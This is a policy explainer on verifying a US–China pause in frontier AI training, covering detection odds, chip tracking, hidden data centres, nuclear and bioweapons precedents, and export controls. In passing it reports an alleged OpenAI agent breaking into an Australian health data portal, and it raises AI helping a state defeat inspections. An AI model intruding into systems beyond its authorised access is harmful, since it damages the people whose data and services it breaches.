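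A leader that pauses also stops producing ideas for others to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The inputs are hypothetical, not estimates of China's position, but the results suggest that a rule delaying American developers by a few weeks would not end their lead, while a two-year pause by one country might.

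Gan also finds that some national rules can raise the risk for the world while lowering it at home. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, slows the leader most when its models are very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up.

### How good detection has to be

Now suppose that both countries have agreed to restrain themselves and one considers cheating. If its rival finds out in time and starts racing too, the cheat gets −10, as in any race. If the lead is worth 9 points and nobody notices, the cheat gets 3. When the chance of detection is d, it can expect

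3 × (1 − d) − 10 × d.

This falls below zero, the payoff from keeping the agreement, once d exceeds 3/13, or about 23%. Inspectors who would catch only one cheat in four could therefore sustain the agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* argues more generally that when a race is dangerous enough for everyone, verification can be far from perfect and still work.

The required chance of detection rises to 58% if the lead is worth 20 points. It also rises if the governments think AI is less dangerous. If they put both risks at a tenth of the figures above, they would need an 89% chance even for a lead worth 9 points. A government that doubts the danger will therefore demand nearly perfect inspections before it signs.

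Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. During a pause both sides keep installing chips, so a secret programme could advance faster the later it started. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six after two years. The two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. The AI Futures Project proposes a pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these periods. A pause that long would probably have to limit the number of new chips as well as their use.

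### Counting chips and finding data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, supervising known ones and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically feasible, leaving aside legal and commercial obstacles, and expect finding hidden chips to fail first.

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre, if China also let them into its factories.

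Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't reassuring because leading models have needed far fewer chips.

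Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier identified every facility that used more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each cluster would need for a forbidden training run, if its chips ran at 40% of their peak.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations (limit in MIRI's draft treaty) | 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar pause) | 10²⁶ (FRONTIER Act threshold) | Chance of finding it from above |
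|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years | Poor: it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years | Low: its cooling looks like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months | Good, unless somebody is hiding it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | High, though concealment is possible |

A developer secretly exceeding a limit of 10²⁶ operations within a year would need a building that satellites can probably see, but for a limit of 10²⁴ the hardware would fit in a container. The strictest limits are therefore the hardest to verify, although their supporters want them because they expect dangerous models to become cheaper to train.

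*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding rogue data centres. Tracking works best if it starts early, because inspectors may later have to look for any untracked chip sold today.

### Checking declared training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. One method is for the developer to save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of the intervals and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of them, rerunning 60 would give a 95% chance of including at least one falsified interval. Power meters could then show whether the declared runs accounted for all the computation at the site.

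*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check such declarations. The first three are security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use or similar signals. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably get around these until engineers have developed and tested them much further. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Governments could use these now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

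Combining the six methods would help. If each method had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. But a cheat will look for the weakest part of the system. Inspectors who are 95% likely to spot a false training record provide little protection if they have only a 10% chance of finding a secret cluster.

A complete shutdown of AI data centers is easier to verify than a rule requiring companies to train AI carefully, because inspectors can check that a building has no power. It would also be far more expensive, because companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. A pause on training alone would cost much less, but inspectors would need a way to tell training from ordinary use without reading company secrets.

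### Cheaper training and published models

If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier, it falls tenfold in about two years. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would then take 1,000, and its developer could train it in a building that looks like any other. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and would eventually have to search ordinary offices.

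Limits on training do nothing about models whose weights are already public, because anyone can download them. Modifying such a model often takes only a few chips, but Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). To join an agreement that restricted the publication of weights, he would have to give up part of that policy.

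Published models may also weaken the incentive to race, because a country gains less from being first if everyone soon has a similar model. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is more stable when the winner's advantage is smaller. A weaker incentive to race would not help against a terrorist who downloads a published model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the worry that very capable AI could help a government defeat the inspections. Inspection methods that work against today's engineers might then fail when they are most needed.

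### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects it. The agency bases its inspection schedule partly on how fast a state could turn the material into a bomb. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one weapon, within about a month. Gan's response window for AI is based on the same reasoning.

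In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Inspections helped keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a protocol that gave inspectors more access to undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the government's account of its plutonium was false. North Korea refused further access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detecting the false account achieved little without an effective response.

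### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the site but could not inspect it, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

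Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could likewise object that inspections would expose their model weights and training methods, which is why Baker and colleagues worked so hard on checks that keep such information confidential.

Training frontier models is more like building nuclear weapons, because it needs scarce equipment that inspectors can count, from a handful of suppliers, in large buildings that use a lot of power. Smaller models are more like biological research, because people can work on them in ordinary rooms and copy the results. AI may also become more like biological research over time, because the computing power needed for a given model keeps falling, whereas a bomb still needs about as much plutonium as it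 did in 1945.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to restrain its development. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held a first dialogue during trade talks in September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence". Both promised another exchange in or before November.

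In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The Chinese state agency Xinhua described a broader aim of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place separately.

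On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A treaty limiting training therefore looks unlikely while he is president, although he and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel is a smaller step that might still be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into a website in either country might trigger a warning. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, but the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting duty would create one, so in this case a national rule would make international cooperation easier.

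### Export controls on chips

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction more than once in 2026. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each chip matched an H100 and they all worked together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

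Congress may now tighten the controls. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill contains three measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026):

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would increase congressional oversight of advanced chip exports. Under a newer version, which Lau and colleagues describe, Chinese customers could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely.
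- The Chip Security Act targets smuggling and would require a way to verify where exported chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

These controls would slow China's research, so it would need longer to catch up and an American pause would be less risky. But they also encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors cannot count. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 for strict controls on satellite exports, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The controls may have contributed to that rise, but demand for AI chips was growing anyway.

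The location checks could be useful beyond export policy, because treaty inspectors would need the same technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia has said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI services more closely than the United States does, but its main rules cover what reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control its content, and many must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. Those rules exempt research and internal use. A national safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding, and no Chinese law is known to cap the size of a training run.

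There is also little sign that China would copy an American pause. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Baker and colleagues report that Chinese officials have backed away from stricter safety proposals, partly because they fear falling behind. American lobbyists have used the same argument against strict rules at home. If Xi agreed to a limit, his government could probably impose it on Chinese companies quickly, but outsiders would need inspections to know whether it had.

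### Existing law at the border

Critics of a national pause often object that it would not bind China, but existing American law is also hard to enforce against people and governments abroad. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none is known to have stood trial. The law works much better when the offence involves goods leaving the country. For example, the department has charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

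If a Chinese state laboratory lost control of an AI system, American victims could expect difficulties similar to those Missouri faced when it sued China over Covid-19. A federal appeals court held that sovereign immunity barred Missouri's claims that China had caused or concealed the pandemic, and allowed only a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim, but China had refused to take part in the case and rejected the ruling.

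The law is easier to enforce across borders when the countries are friendly. Australia says that one of OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal. If Australia wanted compensation, it could sue in the United States, where OpenAI has assets and would have to answer the claim. A Chinese developer that only publishes its models for download might have no assets there for a court to seize.

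Enforcing existing law can also slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. If a judge granted Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing models, Chinese developers would benefit as much as if Congress had ordered the pause. Damages large enough to make companies abandon dangerous projects would have a similar effect. A rule set in advance at least gives negotiators something specific to exchange. Xi could promise to keep Chinese training runs below a stated number of operations, and inspectors could try to check. It would be harder for him to promise that Chinese companies would be as careful as an American jury would expect.
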